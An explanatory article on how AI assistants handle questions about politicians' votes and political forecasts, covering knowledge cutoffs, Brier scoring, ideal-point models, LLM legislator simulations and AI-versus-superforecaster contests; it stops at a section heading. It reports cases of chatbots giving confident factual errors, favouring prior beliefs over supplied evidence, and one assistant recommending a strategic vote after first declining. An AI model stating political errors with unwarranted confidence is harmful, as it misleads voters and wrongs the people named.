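# How AI assistants should answer questions about how politicians will vote and what will happen in politics

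## What is an assistant being asked when someone asks how a politician will vote?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how a senator will vote on a bill, whether a government will survive a confidence vote, or who will win an election. In an invented example, a volunteer for a rail safety group asks, "How will Senator Petrie vote on the Freight Inspection Act next week, and is it worth calling her office?"

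That message contains four questions, and a good answer to one of them can be a bad answer to another.

The first kind of claim is about Petrie's record, meaning what she has said and done. For example, she might have voted for a weaker inspection bill two years ago in a roll-call vote, where the legislature records and publishes each member's choice. She might also have told a local paper last month that the new bill would cost small railroads too much. Anyone can look up both. A claim about the record is already true or false, and an assistant can link to a page that shows which.

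An assistant can only infer what Petrie believes, because only she knows and she may have good reasons not to tell. She may like inspections but worry about the cost, or she may have no view on the cost and have complained about it to win an amendment.

Whether Petrie will vote yes next week is a forecast. An inference about her beliefs isn't enough to settle it, because legislators sometimes vote against their own views, for example under pressure from party leaders or because the bill pays for a bridge at home. Unlike the inference, the forecast can be checked against the vote the Senate publishes next week, but only if it is precise enough. "Petrie will probably support the bill" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether a vote to end debate counts, or what happens if she is absent or the leadership pulls the bill. "If the Senate votes on final passage by December 18, there is a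 70% chance that Petrie votes yes" leaves much less room for dispute.

The question may also be a request for advice. Whether the group should call depends partly on the 70% forecast, but also on how many volunteers it has, whether calls ever sway Petrie, and what the group wants. A railroad lobby and a rail safety group could sensibly respond to the same forecast in opposite ways.

Real conversations slide between these questions without anyone noticing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot in the 2026 primary and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, because she wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the mayoral race. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass,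 over the city council member Nithya Raman. That is advice, but there is a forecast buried in it, since a strategic vote makes sense only given some view of who is likely to finish where. Taylor got the recommendation. If the reply also gave the odds behind it, the story does not mention them. (Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not.)

An assistant can also separate what a politician's record shows from what their party membership suggests. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who asked ChatGPT about immigration in his state's Senate race. The chatbot listed measures that Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported. It had found less material on another candidate, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told Johnson that it had "avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". A guess based on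 her party might well have been right, but Johnson would have had no way to tell it from her record.

### Where the answer comes from

An assistant has two sources for what it tells the volunteer about Petrie. One is training. Before releasing a model, a company trains it on an enormous amount of text, and the model retains much of what that text contained, up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 as the cutoff for that model, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. If a senator introduced the Freight Inspection Act in September, neither model learned about it in training.

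When France called snap elections in the summer of 2024, an Anthropic model whose training data stopped in April of that year could not give the new timing. Parties also make promises late, and *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of chatbots as voting guides, points out that a model is unlikely to capture commitments made during the campaign unless the user prompts it to search online.

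The other source is web search, which gives the assistant the text of current pages to use in its reply, but the assistant has to decide to search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of this with more than 600 prompts about the US midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Anthropic concludes that users are consistently routed to current information, which seems a little generous. Opus 4.7 answered about one prompt in twelve without searching, and the prompts covered matters like candidate lists and election dates, where the need for current information is obvious. That need may be less obvious when a user asks "How will Petrie vote?", because the assistant may judge that it can answer from old information about Petrie.

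Search also finds only what someone has published. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times for its story about Taylor and other voters that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed this and begun posting more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. For an obscure legislator, the best source a search finds may be the legislator's own press office.

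Whatever the source, fluent falsehoods arise when the model writes its reply. A language model produces text a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. This doesn't guarantee that a sentence such as "Petrie voted for the 2024 bill" matches any roll call, and the sentence reads the same whether it does or not. Having the right page at hand helps a lot but doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of language models as go-betweens in politics, cites research in which models given information that conflicted with their training favoured the evidence that fitted their prior view. It also cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 that found deviations of 25 to 54% from parties' official positions, and others in which models stated their errors with unwarranted confidence.

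*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) covered a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The standard was strict, since a single wrong date in a long reply counted as an error, and companies have released better models since. Velez said that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an ordinary internet search rather than a chatbot, and that the tools are becoming more accurate.

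A single error about a key fact can invalidate a forecast, though. If the model invents the vote from two years ago, the 70% has no basis, and the volunteer can't tell that from reading the answer.

### What a 70% forecast claims

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that will clearly either happen or not. The number is useful mainly because it leaves a record that people can compare with the outcome. Words like "likely" are hard to hold anyone to, because one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 90%, and the writer can claim to have been right either way.

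A forecaster's record can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happened. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened.

Another is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecast is a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each forecast scores (*p* − *o*)², and a forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always 0.5. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions would therefore have done better by saying 50% on every one.

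The last column below shows what each forecast scores on average when the true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Honest forecasts get the best average score, whatever the true chance is. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the uncertainty in the event, which the forecaster can't control. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster gains nothing by shading the number up or down. In the table, a forecaster who knows the chance is 70% but says 90% to sound decisive does no better on average than one who says 50%.

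Suppose the assistant says there is a 70% chance that Petrie will vote yes, and Petrie votes no. The vote alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten. A single no vote would, however, refute a forecast of 100%. The vote is still some evidence about the 70% forecast. If a rival had said 40%, the rival gave a no vote a 60% chance and the assistant gave it 30%, so the result favours the rival by two to one, which is too weak to settle whose forecast was better.

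Checking whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes more forecasts than people expect. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. With a hundred such events, usually between about 61 and 79 will happen, so if only 50 do, the forecaster is poorly calibrated. These figures assume the events are unrelated. Forecasts of how a hundred senators will vote on the same bill are not a hundred separate tests, because one late deal between the party leaders can move dozens of votes together. The same is true of a few dozen Senate races on one election night, because a polling error in one state tends to turn up in others.

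Good calibration alone is not much use to the volunteer either. If the Senate splits 50 to 50 on the Freight Inspection Act, an assistant that gave every senator a 50% chance of voting yes is perfectly calibrated, but it hasn't helped her tell which senators will vote yes. Its Brier score is 0.25. Another assistant gives half the senators a 95% chance and the rest a 5% chance, and 95% of the senators vote the way it leaned. It is just as well calibrated, but it has told her how nearly every senator will vote, and its Brier score is better, at about 0.05.

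### Who asks

The volunteer is an advocate, and advocates want to know where a phone call might matter. Lobbyists want to know the same thing for a client, usually for a whole chamber at once. A voter, a student writing an essay, or a journalist may care more about the politician's record than about next week's vote. The journalist also needs a link to the source, because journalists are responsible for any false quotation they publish. Traders on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on events, want a probability and little else. They make money when their own estimate is better than the one implied by the market price.

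Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics depend heavily on the wording of the survey. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 12 to 18, 2026, in which 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) had found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who at least occasionally do. The two figures are compatible because Verasight asked about politics of any kind, while Pew asked about one election. The habit seems to be growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) puts the share of US adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes at 15% in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025.

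Pew also asked the 8% what they wanted from the chatbots. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news summary, reports that 76% of them wanted candidates' positions on issues, 71% wanted to check claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. In the terms of the Petrie question, most of these uses concern the record, and many concern advice. None is a request for a forecast, so the survey doesn't show how often people ask for one. Only 427 respondents were in this group, so the margin of error is about six points.

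Logs of real conversations don't rely on people remembering what they typed. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified the user messages in 4.30 million public chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly wanted information or help with drafting and processing documents, and stated opinions far less often. The users had agreed to release their chats or had shared them by link, so they are not a representative sample of the public, and they presumably don't include lobbyists preparing for client meetings. Professionals do use these tools, however, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) expressly allows campaigns to use its products for internal briefings and planning, while banning campaign messaging at scale.

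Answering the question about Petrie raises four concerns, whoever asks it. The first is accuracy, because the 70% may be no better than a guess from her party label. The second is party balance, because errors that look random for one senator may favour the same party across a thousand. The third is harm to the person named. Petrie is fictional, but real questions name real people, and a false statement about a senator's vote or motives can injure them, sometimes in ways that defamation law covers. The fourth is influence on politics, because a group that knows which senators are undecided knows whom to pressure.

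## How predictable are legislators' votes, and from what information?

A senator's party is enough to predict most of the senator's votes. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) examines contested votes in Congress, those in which a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other. In 2025, Senate Republicans voted with their party on an average of 96% of contested votes, House Republicans on 95%, House Democrats on 93% and Senate Democrats on 92%. Contested votes made up 85.3% of all roll calls that year, above the previous record of 74.6%.

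The baseline is therefore to predict that each legislator will vote with their party, and any more sophisticated method has to beat it. A system that predicts 92% of votes correctly may be using only whether each legislator is a Democrat or a Republican.

Those averages probably make legislation look more predictable than it is, because they include many votes on nominations. Nominations accounted for 338 of the 577 contested votes that Senate Republicans won in 2025. The Senate usually votes twice on a nominee, once to end debate and once to confirm, and Roll Call counts both. A freight bill that costs railroads money in some states but not in others could divide a party in ways that a nomination wouldn't.

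Members also differ widely in how often they break with their party. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, opposed his party on almost 20% of contested votes, while Patty Murray of Washington never did. If a user asks about Fetterman, his own record is a better starting point than his party's average. But a member's record can go out of date. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, broke with his party on 18.6% of contested votes in 2024, under a Democratic president, and on 9% in 2025, under a Republican one.

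The baseline also works only if the forecaster knows how the party will vote. That is easy once the leaders have announced a position, and much harder for a bill that nobody has discussed yet. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) uses a test of 1,548 votes, half for and half against, from the European Parliament, where members sit in political groups that cross national borders. Guessing that each member would vote the way their group usually does was right 65.3% of the time, while guessing that each would vote the way most of their group did on that particular proposal was right 88.3% of the time. Nobody could use the second rule in advance, since it needs the result, but its higher accuracy suggests that much of the difficulty in predicting a member's vote is in predicting what the party will do on that bill.

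### Placing members on a line

A member's past votes say more than the party label does. The standard way to use them is the ideal-point model, which political scientists have developed since the 1980s. It gives each member a number *x*, the ideal point, which is a position on a scale such as left to right. It gives each bill two numbers. The cutpoint *c* is the position at which a member is equally likely to vote yes or no, and *a* measures how sharply the bill divides the members on either side of that point. The chance of a yes vote is then

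P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*x* − *c*)))

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the scale runs from about −2 on the left to 2 on the right, and the Freight Inspection Act has *c* = 0.5 and *a* = −3. The negative *a* means the left supports the bill. Senator Petrie is at 0.2, slightly right of the middle.

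| Member | Position *x* | *a*(*x* − *c*) | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-wing senator | −1.0 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Petrie | 0.2 | 0.9 | 71% |
| A right-wing senator | 1.0 | −1.5 | 18% |

If the bill divided left from right less sharply, with *a* = −1, Petrie's chance would fall to 57% and the right-wing senator's would rise to 38%.

The computer starts with only a grid of yes and no votes and searches for the members' positions and the numbers describing each bill that make the recorded votes most likely. Members who vote alike end up close together, and the researchers decide afterwards what the two ends of the scale mean.

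This can go wrong for a member who is more extreme than the party. Senator Bernie Sanders sometimes votes against the Democrats because a bill is not left-wing enough. A one-dimensional model uses only the fact that Sanders voted with the Republicans, so it moves the senator towards the centre. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (Wu, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used set of positions for members of Congress.

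A bigger problem for the volunteer is that the model estimates *a* and *c* from the votes on the bill. The Senate hasn't voted on the Freight Inspection Act yet, so the volunteer can get Petrie's position but not the bill's.

Researchers tried to fill that gap using the bill's text. Gerrish and Blei (2011) combined ideal points with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts the words of many documents into themes, to predict votes on a new bill from its text. Kraft, Jain and Rush (2016) represented the words of bills as lists of numbers and learned a matching list for each legislator, which allowed for more than one dimension of disagreement. Later systems added data on cosponsors, donors and tweets. All of these systems learn from many past votes, so they have little basis for predicting how a new member will vote.

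### Asking a model to play the legislator

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about politics, so it may need fewer past votes to predict how a legislator will vote. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2025) had a model play each member of the US House through persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a described person.

The profile covers the member's party, committees, education and number of children, some facts about the district, the bills the member has sponsored, and 20 of the member's past votes. The model then evaluates the bill from the perspective of a trustee, who votes for what they think is best for the country; a delegate, who votes the way the district wants; and a follower, who votes the way the party leaders want. It combines the three evaluations into a prediction of yes, no or abstain.

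The model first simulates the votes of the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the committee behind the bill and the members of any related caucus. It then uses those simulated votes as input when it simulates everyone else's.

Li and colleagues tested this on votes by 432 members from 2021 onwards, drawing the profiles from earlier votes and testing on later ones. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and profiles based on only the first 20% of the votes, the system got 91.8% right, compared with 86.5% for the best older method. When the older methods could learn from 60% of the votes, the gap nearly closed, with the system at 92.1% and the best older method at 91.7%. So the role-play seems to help mainly when there is little voting history to learn from.

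They also removed or altered parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 91.8% |
| No facts about the district | 90.9% |
| Names and bill numbers replaced with random numbers | 90.8% |
| Names swapped between members with different views | 90.1% |
| No past votes | 83.4% |
| No personal information, including party | 82.9% |
| No leaders voting first | 80.7% |
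| No profile at all | 78.6% |

Information about a legislator's district hardly affects accuracy, which slightly weakens the view that legislators act as delegates for their constituents. Simulating the party leaders' votes first makes a large difference, possibly because the model can then infer each party's line. When the profile included all available past votes instead of 20, accuracy fell as the record grew.

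The two tests that hide or swap members' names check for leakage, which happens when the answers to a test reach the model through its training data or search results. If GPT-4o-mini were remembering how a particular member voted, hiding the name should reduce its accuracy, and swapping it for another should reduce it much more. Neither change reduced accuracy much, so the model was mostly using the profile.

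Hiding members' names keeps the model from using what its training data said about them, but not what it said about the bills. If the training data included news that a bill passed the House easily, the model can predict yes for member 026 without identifying the member. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, so its training data probably included news about many of these votes, though Li and colleagues don't report its cutoff. The profiles also draw on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes they help to predict.

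Many of the votes may also have been easy to predict. The example in Li and colleagues' paper is a bill for a coin to mark the 250th anniversary of the Marine Corps, which probably few members would oppose. The simulated Republican supports it as trustee, delegate and follower, and the real one also voted yes. The paper doesn't give the share of yes votes or separate close votes from lopsided ones.

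It does give an F1 score, which helps a bit. For each kind of vote, F1 combines precision *P* (the share of predicted no votes, for example, that were correct) with recall *R* (the share of actual no votes that the system predicted). The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so F1 is low if either is low. Li and colleagues average the F1 scores for yes, no and abstain with equal weight and get 92.2%. A system that always predicted yes could not score above 33%, so lopsided votes alone don't explain the result.

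That average is almost implausibly high, because it requires an F1 of at least 77% for abstentions, which are notoriously hard to predict. The paper doesn't explain how the system achieved this.

The most important omission is a comparison with the simple rule that each legislator votes with their party. Li and colleagues compare their system only with five other pieces of software. The 91.8% is close to what the party rule achieves on contested votes in Congress, although the two figures cover different years and different sets of votes. Until someone tests the rule on the same votes, nobody can tell how much the simulation adds to knowing a legislator's party.

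Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, criticize the system for leaving out committees, amendments and negotiations with interest groups. In their simulated legislature, a committee can reject a bill, shrink it or expand it before the full chamber votes. The criticism is fair in Petrie's case, because Petrie might oppose the bill as introduced but support a cheaper version. But the 100 bills in that stage of the simulation are fictional, and the researchers assumed that legislators give 70% weight to their district and 30% to their party. The simulation therefore can't show whether including these steps predicts real votes any better.

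### The European Parliament test

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) ran a more careful test in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*. They tried to predict 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members across 47 prominent votes from 2024. Their best model was the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 that they tried. They chose the Llama models because Meta's stated training cutoff falls before the first of the votes. If that date is right, the training data can't include the results of the votes, although it may include text about similar earlier proposals.

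The researchers gave the model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. To explain the proposal, they also gave it the speeches that the groups' representatives made before the vote, in random order and with the names of people and parties removed. The model then wrote out some reasoning and chose for, against or abstain.

The best version of the simulation reached a weighted F1 of 0.793, which averages the F1 scores for each kind of vote in proportion to how common that kind is. About 77% of the real votes were for, 17% against and 6% abstentions. Always predicting "for" gives an F1 of 0.87 on the "for" votes and zero on the other two kinds, for a weighted F1 of 0.666 in the study. The simulation clearly beats this rule, but the rule already scores fairly high without using any information about the legislator or the proposal.

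A tougher baseline came closer, scoring 0.762 without role-play. The researchers had software judge whether each group's speech was for or against the proposal, then assumed the whole group would vote that way.

The simulation predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. About two thirds of the speeches supported the proposals, which may have pushed it towards yes. Even without a persona, the same model favoured 43 of the 47 proposals. Members often abstain for tactical reasons, for example to avoid voting against either their national party or their European group when the two disagree. Simulated members have no careers to protect, which may be why they rarely abstained.

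Accuracy varied widely between the groups:

| Group | Leaning | Simulation | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | Far left | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Greens/EFA | Green, left | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| S&D | Centre-left | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Renew | Liberal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EPP | Centre-right | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| ECR | Right | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| ID | Far right | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The scores are worst at the two ends of the spectrum, and anyone asking about a far-right member would get a much less reliable answer than someone asking about a liberal. But the simulation also adds the most there. Renew's members voted for nearly everything, so the high score for Renew took no insight, and the simulation did no better than a rule that always says yes. (Whether errors like these favour one side is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

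Kreutner and colleagues also replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite. The simulated centrists mostly kept their votes, but simulated members of the far left and the right changed theirs much more often. Real members of ID presumably don't change sides because of one speech.

A smaller Llama model scored 0.681 with only the member's name, 0.722 with the national party added, and 0.728 with everything else added as well, so most of the improvement came from knowing the party.

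The member's own speech in the debate is stronger evidence, and Yang and colleagues gave it to their models. On their evenly balanced test, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 84.2% right with the speech and about 50% without it, no better than chance. Members often more or less announce their vote in the speech, so the test partly measures reading comprehension. GPT-4o sometimes misread the speeches. It took one member's complaints about slow implementation for opposition, although the speech ended in support, and it missed sarcasm.

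The pattern across groups also changed. When GPT-4o had speeches to read, it did well on the far-right ID, at 86.1%, and worst on the Greens, at 66.2%. The parties a model predicts badly therefore seem to depend on what information it has, and may differ between assistants. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer ones probably read speeches better, but for many members and bills there is no speech to read.

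### Who breaks ranks

The volunteer wants to know which legislators might defect, meaning vote against the majority of their own party. She already expects loyal members to vote with their party, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well defections can be predicted.

Suppose members of a party cast 1,000 votes and side with the party 95% of the time. Predicting that they always side with the party gets 950 votes right but finds none of the 50 defections. Another method flags 60 votes as defections and is right about 25 of them. It makes 35 false alarms and misses the other 25 defections, so it gets 940 votes right. The second method is less accurate overall but far more useful to someone who wants to know who will defect.

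Neither Li and colleagues nor Kreutner and colleagues report how many defections their systems correctly predicted, but the European results offer indirect evidence. For the centre-left, liberal and green groups, the simulation usually got the group's position right, so most of its mistakes in those groups were about members who broke with their group.

One difficulty is that members of the same party are often very alike. Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, estimated positions for 225 members of Switzerland's National Council from 1,000 of its votes, using an ideal-point model with two parameters per vote. They asked language models to guess these positions on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average error of 0.75. The best method in their main comparison, which added facts from a database of the Swiss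 parliament and three worked examples, had an average error of 0.58. Assigning every member their party's average position gave an average error of only 0.30.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, because the party averages came from the true scores, which the models didn't have. The prompt also included an instruction not to rely only on the party label, though doing so would have worked well. Still, if the party average is that close to the true score, information about the individual legislator can add little accuracy.

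Knowing about particular issues may be more useful than knowing a legislator's general position. In 2023 Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of two US senators was more conservative, running each of the 5,151 possible pairs of 102 senators three times. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating players from the results of their matches. The model gives each senator a number, and the gap between two senators' numbers determines the odds that ChatGPT names one rather than the other as more conservative.

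The resulting scale had a correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of that correlation comes from separating Democrats from Republicans, and among Republicans alone it was 0.649.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT which senator in each pair was more likely to support gun control. On the resulting scale, Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican near the middle of his party on the general ideology scale, ranked as the Republican most favourable to gun control. The researchers tested the gun-control scale against the vote on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, a gun bill that 15 Republican senators and every Democrat supported. ChatGPT's training data stopped in September 2021, so it could not have seen the vote. Among the 45 Republicans in the analysis, the scale helped to explain who voted yes, even after accounting for general ideology.

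This is some of the better evidence that a language model contains information about defectors that their party and overall voting record don't reveal. It isn't a forecast, because the researchers fitted the relationship after the vote and nobody had asked the model beforehand to identify the 15. It also covers only one bill.

Votes in one chamber can also help predict votes in the other. The Senate often votes well after the House, so *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) uses House votes to predict which senators will break with their party. Its method predicts by default that senators will vote with their party, then gives each senator a "flip score", which is higher the more closely the senator resembles a House member of the same party who defected on the same bill. If no House member of that party defected, the score is zero. That seems too confident, since a senator can be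 the first to defect. The method also can't identify likely defectors on a bill that starts in the Senate.

### From votes to passage

The rail safety group presumably cares more about whether the bill passes than about how Petrie votes. Going from a prediction about Petrie's vote to one about the bill takes some arithmetic and one assumption that is easy to miss.

Suppose 48 senators are certain to vote yes, the bill needs 51, and five senators are undecided, each with an 80% chance of voting yes. The bill passes if at least three of the five support it. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows:

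- exactly three vote yes: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- exactly four vote yes: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
- all five vote yes: 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

These add up to 94%. Now suppose the five always vote the same way, perhaps because they are all waiting for the same amendment. The bill's chance of passing is then 80%, so its chance of failure has risen from 6% to 20%, even though the forecast for each senator is unchanged.

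Senators' votes are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is an even chance of a deal on costs, and each of the five senators has a 95% chance of voting yes with a deal and 65% without one. Each senator's overall chance of voting yes is still 80%. The bill passes 99.9% of the time with a deal and 76% of the time without one, which averages to 88%. An assistant that combines individual forecasts as if they were independent will usually be too confident in the result, whether it predicts that the bill will pass or fail. With five senators at 40% each, the bill has a 32% chance of passing if they vote independently and a 40% chance if they all vote the same way.

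The same calculation gives the chance that Petrie is the pivotal legislator, whose vote decides the outcome given how the others vote. If Petrie is one of the five, this happens when exactly two of the other four vote yes. The chance of that is 15% if the legislators vote independently, and zero if the other four always vote the same way as each other.

All of this assumes that the Senate votes at all. If there is an even chance that the leaders bring the bill to the floor, the 94% becomes 47%. A procedural fight over an unrelated matter can also delay a bill, and even a perfect forecast of members' views on the bill would miss this. In April 2025, a small group of House Republicans wanted to let new parents vote by proxy. Their leaders added language blocking this to a resolution that would also have opened debate on a voter ID bill. The group joined the Democrats to defeat the resolution,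 which delayed the voter ID bill.

Some researchers predict whether a bill will pass without predicting individual members' votes. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 99 bills about AI from several jurisdictions, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. A model given a summary of the bill scored 0.80, lower than the 0.86 scored by a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress.

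The models pulled ahead, reaching 0.89, when they also received a dated list of events leading up to the bill. This fits the other evidence that recent news about a bill can be more useful for prediction than its text. But many of the events that Le and colleagues checked came from analyses published after the bill's date, so the lists may reflect hindsight. A version with several simulated participants reached 0.96, but 64% of the bills had been decided before the training of the models it used ended.

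The prompts included a base rate, meaning how often the outcome has occurred in comparable cases. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, 14 (2.5%) became law, though a few of the others are from the current Congress and could still pass. Someone who gave each bill a 2.5% chance without reading any of them would get a Brier score of about 0.024, so an excellent score on bill passage does not necessarily show skill.

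The 2.5% figure is a sensible starting point for an AI bill introduced last week, but it would be far too low for one with 48 certain supporters and a scheduled vote, because most of the bills that failed presumably never got that far.

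## How accurate are AI forecasts of political events?

The surest way to keep the answers to a forecasting test out of AI systems' training data and web searches is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The organisers publish a question such as "Will the government lose a confidence vote before March 1?", each system submits a probability by a deadline, and the organisers wait for the outcome.

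The alternative is a backtest, in which researchers ask a model about past events and try to hide everything published afterwards. This is quicker, but later news is hard to keep out. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) searched for news from before each question's creation date, but the results sometimes included later articles, which they had to remove.

Live tests are slow, so companies have often released better models by the time the results come in. Nobody can rerun one exactly, because the web will contain the answers by then. Some questions are also nearly settled by the time a system answers them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test called Prophet Arena, which leaves out forecasts from the last three hours before an event is decided because by then the score depends mostly on which system has the latest news.

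### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench is a live test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and presumably include most of the questions about elections and governments.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts. Cassi's system ranked highest and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI had already caught up with superforecasters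 on dataset questions in May. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers.

An AI system whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters may still be modestly less accurate. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-value was about 0.15 for the xAI and DeepMind systems.

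The human forecasts also date from 2024. The AI systems have mostly answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* compares the test to a race that the humans left two years ago. That complaint is fair about the questions but less convincing about the forecasters, who probably haven't improved much since 2024. The old forecasts are still a usable standard if the adjustment for difficulty is sound, but nobody can be sure that it is without a new round.

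The company also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute objected instead that the comparison is unfair to a single model, because the human score is the median of a crowd, which usually beats any one member. That objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

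### The Metaculus contests

A contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoids the problem of old human forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one, and hides its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems so that the systems can't copy them.

In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, combined their forecasts, and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecast. The bot team finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had finished 20.03 points behind.

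These points are based on the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave the actual outcome. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a 70% chance, a gap of 1.25 points means the bots gave it about 69%, and a gap of 20 points means they gave it about 57%.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for all the contests so far, including one whose results came out on December 1:

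| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps between Metaculus's professional forecasters and AI is statistically significant, though the spring interval extends to a human lead of almost five points. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led "by a large margin" in every contest, but that is no longer true.

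In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. However, Metaculus ranks by total points, which penalises bots for skipping questions. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions had a higher average score than six of the professionals, although its questions may have been easier. By summer, only four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

### What if the system just repeats the market?

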